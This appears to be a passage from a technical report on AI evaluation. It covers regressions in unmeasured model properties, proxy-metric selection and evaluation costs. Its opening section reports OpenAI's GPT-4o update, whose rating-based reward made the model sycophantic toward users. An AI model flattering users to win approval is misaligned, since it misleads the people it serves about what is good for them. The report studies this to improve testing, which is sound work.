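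The main warning came from expert testers who talked with the model before release, some of whom reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward had already trained the model to earn good ratings. A favourable result could show that users approved of the answers, but not that the answers were good for them. If users reward flattery, adding more of them to the trial would have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

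OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night, engineers changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The account gives no measurement of sycophancy before and after the update, so the size of the increase is unknown. It also doesn't report an experiment that separates the effects of the individual changes.

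OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even if the user trial looks good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process and planned an earlier trial with volunteers. These steps directly address the known gap but help less with behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

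### A habit that spread between models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the search. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, but this did not look especially alarming.

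After the launch of GPT-5.4 in early 2026, staff and users noticed a larger increase. A second investigation found that Nerdy, a personality that users could choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Such mentions were thus nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem.

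The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training the habit grew by almost the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. It explains how this could create a loop, in which a model that has picked up the habit writes examples and training on those examples strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed its mentions of goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

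The model's mentions of goblins did little harm, but they are a clear public record of a side effect of post-training that persisted beyond the version in which it began. No benchmark score fell as the habit spread. The habit happened to be easy to measure because "goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count. A reward that made the model slightly overconfident would leave no such marker. The explanation for the spread is less certain. OpenAI observed the habit growing in both kinds of answer at once, which is consistent with transfer from one to the other, but it reports no training run without the reward for comparison.

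### Faults that users found first

Anthropic has published accounts of two periods in which its products got worse. The more recent one, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026 and concerns Claude Code, an assistant for programmers. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Result of testing before release | What went wrong |
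|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter thinking time by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse answers, much less waiting | Users wanted the better answers |
| Clearing old reasoning when a user resumed work after an hour or more | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so the model became forgetful |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final answer | 16 to 20 April | No regressions in several weeks of testing | A broader set of tests included one with a 3% drop |

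The length limit most closely matches the problem of unmeasured properties. Claude Opus 4.7, then about to be released, tended to write too much, and the developers wanted shorter answers. They saw no sign of damage in the tests they chose. During the later investigation, they removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran more tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic doesn't name the test or give a margin of error. A drop on one test out of many could partly be chance, but that is less likely because it occurred in both models.

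The shorter thinking time had a different cause. Anthropic had measured the loss but wrongly judged that the gain in speed was worth it. The memory bug was an ordinary programming mistake that appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, and the engineers took more than a week to find it.

The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". These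 complaints don't show how much damage each change did. A 3% drop on one test could hardly make a tool unusable by itself, and most of the complaints that prompted the investigation came before the limit on length.

The earlier period was August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the causes, which were all in the systems that run the models for customers. A routing error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models for several days. A fault in a compiler, which translates programs for a particular chip, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes by 12 September.

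Users again noticed the decline first, and Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations had missed it. Testing a checkpoint before release could not have prevented the decline, because the faults lay outside the model. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in more places. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, found it more striking that Anthropic apparently had no *unit tests*, small automatic checks of single components. Hearn has a point about the compiler fault, because a direct check of one calculation can be quicker and more sensitive than a broad test of answer quality, where averaging hides a rare error.

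### Code that works but gets harder to change

A program can pass all its tests while becoming harder to understand and extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this in programs written by AI agents. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, an agent first writes a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to other languages, then adds more complex kinds of search. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. Hidden tests check what the program does.

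The researchers also measured two properties that those tests ignore. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. The other property, which Orlanski and colleagues call structural erosion, is how far a program's complexity has gathered in a few complicated functions. Each function receives a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

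The score is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with 20 paths and ten 16-line functions with 4 paths each. The large function has a weight of 200 and the small ones 16 each, so the score is 200 ÷ 360, or 0.56.

Fifteen models took part, using their developers' own coding tools. Complexity became more concentrated in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and the code became more verbose in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The main function of one program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of a shared helper.

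Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 public Python projects. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 on concentration, against 0.34 for the projects, and 0.44 on verbosity, against 0.19. Concentration also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code. That ratio is hard to interpret, because each step for the agents adds a whole feature, while the steps for the human projects are randomly sampled changes of any size. The verbosity scores may also favour the human projects, since the researchers based their patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen from agents. But those patterns cannot explain the increase in verbosity over time, because nearly all of it came from duplicated code.

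The experiment is a weaker example of the main problem than it first appears. The agents never saw any test results, so nobody was selecting or training on the tests during the experiment. The decline therefore looks more like neglect than a trade-off, although the models' earlier training may have rewarded working code at the expense of tidy code. The pass rate for main functions also fell, from 64.6% at the start of the problems to 35.5% at the end, so a developer watching only the tests would have known that something was wrong.

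Asking models for better code raised its quality more than it slowed the decline in quality. The researchers gave three models a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. For GPT-5.5, this cut concentration from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. With one exception among the three models, quality still got worse from stage to stage. With the prompt, GPT-5.5 also passed every test at 9.2% of stages instead of 14.8%, a difference of 11 stages. A short instruction can apparently improve code quality somewhat, but it may reduce correctness, and a team that judged prompts only by their pass rates would choose the one that produced messier code.

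### Properties that held steady or improved

The same studies also contain evidence that testing one property can protect others. In OlmPool, HELMET scores rose and fell closely with two other measures of long-document ability. One is RULER, which mainly uses artificial tasks such as finding a planted fact in a long text, and the other measures how well a model predicts words that depend on distant passages. A team that tested only one of the three would probably have protected performance on all of them. This fits the expectation that an untested property does well when it shares most of its causes with a tested one.

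Some changes that save time and memory do no detectable damage. Bertsch and colleagues trained a few models with most of their arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which makes each calculation less exact. This could harm long-document ability without affecting short tests. In one pair of otherwise identical models, the less exact version scored 0.8 points lower on HELMET, and in the other it scored 3.9 points higher. The researchers attribute both differences to chance. They did not use the format for the attention calculations, where they think it might do harm. The results were less reassuring for grouped-query attention, which compresses the data that a model stores while reading. The Llama design scored 52.4 with 8 sets of stored data per layer, but 49.1 with 4.

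Code quality improved in one company's models and not in another's:

| Model | Main functions correct (% of stages) | All tests passed (% of stages) | Concentration of complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.1 | 9.7 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7 | 11.2 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8 | 10.7 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8 | 14.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7 | 9.2 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
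| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3 | 9.7 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8 | 8.2 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Each more capable version of OpenAI's models wrote better-organised and less repetitive code. The increase in concentration for Anthropic's models is small and could be due to chance, because there were only 36 problems and programs varied widely. Code did not necessarily get messier as models became more capable, but it did not reliably get tidier either. OpenAI may have trained its models to write cleaner programs, so the comparison cannot show that their improvement was a by-product of greater capability.

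In the same table, the share of stages with correct main functions rose by 8 percentage points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, but the share without a single failed test fell by 1. For OpenAI's models, the corresponding gains were about 11 and 5 points. A model can get much better at the central part of a task but not much better at completing all of it correctly. Part of the reason is that later stages in this benchmark repeat the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can cause failures throughout the rest of a problem. Even so, a developer who tracked only the main functions would overestimate how much more dependable the newer models had become.

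### Why published failures do not give a rate

These cases don't show how often untested properties get worse, because companies investigate and explain changes that caused complaints but have little reason to write about an update that did no harm. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures and then disappointed in use. They conclude that this gap is systematic. Their collection establishes that it occurs in several fields, including education, medicine, law and software, but can't establish what share of all systems fail, because it includes only failures.

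Many of the examples also involve poor performance with no decline from an earlier version. A widely used system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases despite strong results in its developer's own tests. This was a serious failure of measurement, but it doesn't show that the system got worse.

The public record leaves out successful updates, which makes the erosion of untested properties look more common than it is, and losses that nobody noticed, which have the opposite effect. The known cases involve symptoms that users could see, such as flattery, forgetfulness and mentions of goblins. A small decline in the accuracy of medical answers would be much harder for any one user to recognise.

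Even a complete record from one company might be too short to show how often updates have serious undetected faults. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year when it described the sycophancy problem. Suppose that exactly one of five such updates had a serious undetected fault. The usual 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from below 1% to about 70%.

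Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers report every run. In SlopCodeBench, complexity became more concentrated in 77% of attempts, which is a real rate because the other 23% are also reported. But it covers only one property, which the researchers chose because they expected it to decline. Bertsch and colleagues likewise picked architectural features with a known connection to attention or text length, so their results don't show how often an arbitrary design choice harms an untested ability. To estimate a general rate, researchers would have to choose versions without regard to complaints and choose properties before seeing any results.

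## Choosing fast measures that predict the slow ones

A fast measure is useful if it leads a team to the same decisions as the slow measure would. A team can check this before relying on the measure by scoring a set of changes both ways and counting how often the two scores agree. The check takes a lot of compute because someone has to train the large models that the small trials were meant to make unnecessary. Ai2 has run this check for one common decision, the choice of pre-training data.

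### How often small trials pick the right dataset

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora (collections of text). They trained each combination of size and corpus with three random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data, for a total of 1,050 models. They used the 1-billion-parameter models to represent the finished system, and judged one corpus better than another if its models at that size had a higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

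The researchers then asked how often smaller models would have picked the same winner:

decision accuracy = pairs of options that both tests rank the same way ÷ all pairs

Suppose four corpora rank A, B, C, D from best to worst with small models, and A, C, B, D with large ones. The two rankings match on five of the six pairs, all except B and C, so decision accuracy is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

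Ranking corpora by the results of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, using roughly 2% of the larger models' computation. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolating it. None predicted better than ranking the corpora at one size with the same amount of computation.

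With an error rate of one in five, about 60 of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 corpora would be ranked the wrong way round. A team that makes 50 such choices should expect about ten mistakes, and the chance of getting ten independent choices in a row right is only 11%. If every choice mattered equally, the team would get 60% of the benefit that perfect choices have over tossing a coin, because each mistake cancels a success. The real loss is probably smaller, since most mistakes should involve corpora that are nearly equal. If the misjudged pairs differed half as much as the others, the team would keep 78% of the benefit. These figures are illustrative and assume that the mistakes are unrelated. If a measure always favoured text resembling quiz questions, it would push the model the same way each time, and the mistakes would add up.

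Small trials also miss crossovers, in which one corpus is worse for small models but better for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues saw the trends cross often, though they could not easily tell true crossovers from chance. Their test covers a roughly sevenfold increase in size, from 150 million parameters to 1 billion. Commercial developers make much larger increases, for which the 80% figure may not hold.

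The choice of benchmark matters as much as the size of the trial. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train the large models. Rankings from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were hardly better than guessing until the large models themselves were well into training.

### Signal and noise

Why does one benchmark give reliable rankings and another not? Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trace much of the difference to two quantities that are cheap to calculate:

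signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score

noise = standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints ÷ average score

A benchmark's signal is the spread in scores among different models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by their average score. Its noise is the variation in one model's score across the last checkpoints of its training run, also divided by the average. For example, if models score between 36 and 44 with an average of 40, the signal is 0.2. If the scores of one model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the noise is 0.02 and the ratio of signal to noise is 10. A benchmark with twice the signal but four times the noise would have a ratio of 5 and would probably be a worse guide.

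Heineman and colleagues studied 30 benchmarks using 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Neither signal nor noise alone was closely related to decision accuracy, but the ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. A team can therefore get a rough idea of which benchmarks to trust from small models alone.

One way to improve a benchmark is to drop the parts with the lowest ratios. The 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 percentage points higher than the full test. For AutoBencher, whose questions a language model wrote, using only six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. Some of the discarded questions were faulty. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a noisy subject can still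 be important, and a team that keeps only 16 subjects stops checking the other 41.

Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints also raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, although for many individual benchmarks it changed by less than a point. Averaging needs no extra training, only more runs of the test. The largest gains came from replacing right-or-wrong marking with a continuous score.

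### Scoring models that cannot yet answer

A small model that guesses on a four-option test gets about 25% right regardless of its training data. With 1,000 questions, that score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from chance, which can easily hide the effect of a better dataset. On mathematics problems that require a written answer, the same model scores close to zero.

Bits per byte, the probability score that Ai2 used for its smallest Olmo 3 models, can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model gives a correct ten-byte answer a probability of 5% and a wrong answer 20%. A better dataset raises the correct answer to 10% and leaves the wrong one unchanged. The model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy stays the same, but its score improves from 0.43 to 0.33 bits per byte.

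Heineman and colleagues compared the two kinds of score when 150-million models predict the ranking of 1-billion models:

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy with the usual score | Decision accuracy with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
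| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The mathematics rows look better than they are because the large models are also scored in bits per byte, so the table shows only that one probability score predicts another. In a stricter test, Magnusson and colleagues used the small models' probabilities to predict the large models' accuracy. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks but stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks. This leaves the link between bits per byte and solved mathematics problems unproven at this size. It doesn't prove that bits per byte is useless for mathematics, because models with 1 billion parameters solve so few problems that their accuracy ranking may be mostly luck.

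Probability scores also lose their advantage as models grow. Accuracy tended to become the better predictor once the small trials used more than about a tenth of the target computation. This supports how Ettinger and colleagues divided OlmoBaseEval, the test suite for Olmo 3's base models. Its Base Easy set uses bits per byte and guides decisions made with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Its Base Main set uses ordinary scores and guides midtraining and the final pre-training run. To find where each set works, Ettinger and colleagues tested 25 small models from an earlier project and 70 public ones, which together spanned a ten-million-fold range of training computation.

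They also checked each benchmark for noise, using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and ten outside models trained with similar compute. They removed BoolQ because models kept switching between the more common answer and the less common one. CruxEval, in which a model predicts the inputs and outputs of programs, was also noisy, but they kept it because no other test measured the same ability. They reported it separately so that its noise would not dominate the average. This is often better than removing a noisy benchmark, because its scores still give some information about the ability.

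### Reading more from each model

Two methods from 2026 get more information from a model without having it write an answer. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) have the model read a worked solution by an expert, either a person or a stronger model. At every token, they compare the expert's choice with the model's predictions. They combine ten basic measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 candidate measures. A single reading of the solution is enough to compute all of them.

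Patel and colleagues tested 80 candidate measures on Magnusson and colleagues' 25 corpora. The best reached a decision accuracy above 85% with a hundred-thousandth of the target computation, while ordinary benchmark scores needed more than a tenth of it to do as well. Patel and colleagues chose this measure based on its results on those 25 corpora, so it may do less well on new ones. They also found that the best measure for choosing data was not the best for comparing models.

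A second test ranked 18 finished models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. A weighted combination of the measures reached a rank correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks that were not used to set the weights, compared with 0.36 for the loss on ordinary web text. This result is useful for choosing a model to download, but it is weaker evidence for the inner loop, because the 18 models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and a developer usually chooses between two versions of the same size.

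In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) instead train a *probe*, a small network that uses the numbers inside the model as it reads a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They must run the full test at least once to get training examples, but the probe can then evaluate a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model in 3 minutes rather than 47. For the reasoning version, which writes long answers, the speed-up is about 230-fold.

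If the probe compares a question that the model can answer with one that it can't, it rates the first as likelier to succeed about 79% of the time. A probe trained early in pre-training still managed 75% at the end. But this figure concerns the ranking of questions within one checkpoint, and a developer needs a ranking of checkpoints. Liu and colleagues' own test of damaged models shows how different the two can be. They added random noise to the parameters of one checkpoint:

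| Checkpoint | True average score | Score predicted by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Slightly damaged | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Badly damaged | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The probe correctly predicted a drop, but less than a third of its actual size, and its ability to rank questions barely changed. A team could use such a probe as an early warning if it treated a small predicted drop as a sign of a possible large one. It would first have to measure how much the prediction varies between healthy checkpoints. Neither of these studies tests the ability to handle long documents, which the usual in-loop benchmarks failed to predict in OlmPool.

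### Predicting the effect of a change

The correlation that matters in the selection formula is the one across candidate changes, and it can even have the opposite sign to the one across finished models. Suppose a team uses a multiple-choice test as a fast measure of how well a model explains its reasoning, which expert readers grade slowly. The team has both scores for four existing models and for four changes to the 7-billion model. All the figures are illustrative:

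| Model or change | Fast measure | Expert grade |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 40 | 20 |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 55 | 33 |
| Model with 30 billion parameters | 70 | 47 |
| Model with 100 billion parameters | 80 | 58 |
| Change A: more quiz-style data | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| Change B: stricter filtering of web pages | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Change C: more worked solutions | +0.5 | +2.0 |
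| Change D: more varied instructions | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Across the four models, the correlation is above 0.99, driven by model size, and the fast measure ranks all six pairs correctly. Across the four changes, the correlation is −0.79 and is not driven by model size, and the fast measure ranks only one pair correctly, C above D. A team that trusted the first result would adopt change A and lose a point, whereas change C would have gained two.

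OlmoBaseEval may have a mild form of this problem. Ettinger and colleagues grouped benchmarks partly by how similarly they ranked 70 outside models, expecting the benchmarks in a group to respond alike to new data. The outside models differ in size and much else, so this expectation needs a separate check. The models trained on Magnusson and colleagues' corpora could provide one, because models of the same size differ only in their data and random seed.

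Online companies face the same problem in their user trials, known as *A/B tests*. A test typically lasts a few weeks at most, but the company may want to know how a change will affect the number of people still using the service in six months. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives a standard example of a bad proxy. Users who click more also tend to buy more, yet a clickbait headline can raise clicks and lower purchases.

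Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, therefore judge a proxy by how well its measured effect in a trial tracks the true long-term effect:

proxy quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ spread)

Here r is the correlation, across trials, between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome. Noise is the variance of the measurement error in one trial, and spread is the variance of the true effects on the proxy. Noise falls as a trial gets larger, so the best proxy can depend on the size of the trial. Suppose one proxy has r = 0.9 and four times as much noise as spread, while a steadier one has r = 0.5 and a quarter as much noise as spread. In a small trial the steadier proxy is better, with a quality of 0.45 against 0.40. With ten times as many users, the noise falls to a tenth, and the first proxy is better, with 0.76 against 0.49.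 Similarly, bits per byte, the steadier score, is better for small models, and accuracy, the more direct one, is better for large models.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 past tests of a recommendation system. They combined three proxies, with weights that depended on the size of each test, and reached a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the share of changes whose direction the proxy predicts correctly is ½ + arcsin(quality) ÷ π, or about 60% for a quality of 0.30. That is poor for any one decision, but the figure includes tests with effects too small to matter, and companies usually act only on clear results. By the same formula, the 80% found for 150-million-parameter models corresponds to a correlation of 0.81.

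Past experiments can also make a proxy look more predictive than it is. If both scores come from the same users, a group that happens to contain many enthusiasts will score higher on both. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) reports that this exaggerated the link between a short-term and a long-term measure in 96 comparisons at Netflix. Model developers face the same risk when they take both scores from one training run, because a lucky seed can improve both. They can avoid it by taking the fast score from one seed and the slow score from another.

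Correcting for the shared error by calculation is less clearly worthwhile. Provenzano studied 69 possible proxies in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando, measuring the proxy on one half of the customers and the long-term outcome on the other half. Ranking the proxies by their shared error gave much the same order as this cleaner comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.65, because the error reflected how the two measures were related among customers. In simulations based on the same data, leaving the error in ranked 82% of pairs of proxies correctly, compared with 73% and 64% for two methods that removed it completely. A few experiments with large effects dominated the data, so for a typical proxy the 262 experiments were only about as informative as ten.

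So when past experiments are few, correlation across users or across models can be evidence, and it is a reasonable way to shortlist measures. It can't replace checking those measures against actual changes, because whether the correlation predicts the right direction depends on the kind of change.

Most of the 26 experts at a workshop described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. They came from 15 online platforms and four universities. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions clustered in a few areas, including changes to content quality. Facebook, for example, switched off some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. Their activity was higher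 after a month but lower after two years.

The participants generally agreed that a proxy works well only for the class of change on which the company tested it. For example, a proxy learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to the ranking of posts. They also found it hard to beat the simplest proxy, an early reading of the long-term measure. For a model developer, the equivalent is a short version of the slow test that needs little compute, such as the brief training on long documents that separated good designs from bad ones in OlmPool.

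### A procedure for choosing

A developer should first collect past changes that have both a fast and a slow score. The collection should include rejected changes, since Sigerson and colleagues warn that companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, which leaves an unrepresentative archive. The past changes should also resemble future ones. Netflix evaluated a new proxy on 123 past tests chosen for their similarity to the tests that the proxy would guide, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). A developer would similarly separate changes to data, architecture and post-training.

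Next, the team computes decision accuracy for each fast measure and each target property. The options compared should include the unchanged system, because the most common decision is whether to accept a change at all. *PROXIMA* (2026), which tests proxies on two public datasets and 80 simulated experiments, reports that getting the direction right matters more for decisions than a high correlation.

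Decision accuracy estimated from only a few past changes is imprecise. If the true decision accuracy is 80% and scores follow a bell curve, 20 changes give an estimate within about 10 points of the true value, and 50 changes give one within about 6. Trying many measures adds to the problem, because some will score well by luck. If 80 unrelated measures each had a true decision accuracy of 70%, the best would almost certainly score above 80% on 20 changes. The team should therefore choose measures using some of the changes and confirm the choice on the rest.

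It can then pick the cheapest set that is good enough. In this illustrative case, the team has 50 past changes and wants at least 80% for each property:

| Fast measure | Cost per change | Mathematics | Programming | Long documents | Admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte on mathematics solutions | $5 | 84% | 68% | 53% | 50% |
| Bits per byte on programs | $5 | 66% | 87% | 55% | 49% |
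| Written answers to both kinds of problem | $80 | 86% | 90% | 57% | 52% |
| Short training on long documents, then a test | $700 | 58% | 60% | 83% | 51% |

The cheapest adequate set consists of the two bits-per-byte scores and the long-document trial, for $710. The written answers would add $80 for an apparent gain of 2 or 3 points, which is within the margin of error. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. A team might accept 70% for a dataset that it can remove next week but want far more for an architecture that it must keep throughout pre-training. The team should also send close calls to a slower test. In Magnusson and colleagues' largest models, changing only the seed could produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points in a benchmark score, so a one-point difference between two single runs means little.

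No measure in the table predicts whether the model admits uncertainty, and adding more benchmarks like these would probably not help. The team should list that property as uncovered, along with the slow test that checks it or a note that no such test exists. Good results on held-back benchmarks don't justify shortening the list of uncovered properties. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the tests used in development largely carried over to held-back tests, which is good evidence against narrow overfitting. But Olmo 3's four held-back benchmarks each match an ability the developers were already trying to improve, so even perfect results on them would not be evidence about a property nobody was working on.

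## Making expensive evaluations cheaper

The price of a test largely determines whether a team can run it after every change. Testing a model on a short set of questions can cost less than a dollar. One of Ai2's dataset trials costs $700, and having an agent reproduce 20 research papers costs about $9,500. Researchers can rank models on question sets for at most a hundredth of the full price. They have saved much less on agent tasks and almost nothing on tests that involve training a model.

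### What evaluations cost

In a *static* benchmark, the model answers each of a fixed set of questions in a single reply. Agent tasks cost more because the model takes many steps and processes more text at each one. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $0.004 for a programming question from HumanEval and $1.19 for a task from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a bug in real software. Other tests are expensive because they include hours of training on GPUs.

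Most of the prices below come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 article on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Ndzomga (2026) calculated the medians in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*. The HumanEval price is calculated from the cost per question.

| Test | What one evaluation involves | Price |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 short programming questions | $0.70 |
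| HELM (2022 prices) | 42 sets of questions and other language tasks | $85 to $10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs by an agent | $4 to $1,600; median $163 |
| GAIA | 165 research questions that require tools | $8 to $2,829; median $140 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 to $1,610; median $276 |
| The Well | 80 training runs of 12 hours, to test one network design | $2,400 |
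| MLE-bench | 75 data-science competitions in which an agent trains models | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers for an agent to reproduce | $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total | $40,000 |

The MLE-bench and PaperBench figures are for OpenAI models from 2024, so a current model could cost more or less. The ranges for agents are wide because the cost depends on the model and the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and memory and controls when it retries. Spending more doesn't reliably improve the result. On Online Mind2Web, one model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another pair cost $171 and completed 42%. A team may therefore save more by choosing a cheaper scaffold than by removing tasks, as long as the scaffold resembles the one its users will have.

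A developer pays these prices many times. The research group EleutherAI released 2,464 checkpoints of its Pythia models, and Hugging Face cites a warning that evaluating that many can cost more than pre-training the models.

Evaluations have remained expensive even as AI prices have fallen. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, partly because the models had become larger. Developers can't save money by switching to a cheaper model that does the same job, as users can, because they have to test the model they are building.

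### Asking fewer questions

The simplest saving is to draw a random subset of the questions and average the results. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a model's score on a random subset is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of questions the model gets right and n is the number of questions in the subset. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 questions and 2.3 points with 400. Halving it takes four times as many questions, so a small random subset can reveal only large changes.

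*Anchor items* are questions that each represent a group of similar ones. To find them, a team records which questions each of its earlier models got right, groups the questions that the same models tended to get right, and keeps the most central question in each group. It then tests a new model only on those questions and weights each result by the size of its group. If one group contains 700 of 14,000 questions, its anchor item counts for 5% of the score.

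*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, also takes account of how hard each question is. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance.
- a is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

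The team estimates a and b for every question from the results of earlier models. It then gives the new model a small selection of questions and finds the θ that best fits the answers. It can use θ to calculate the model's chance of success on each skipped question, and so predict the full score. For instance, if a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2.

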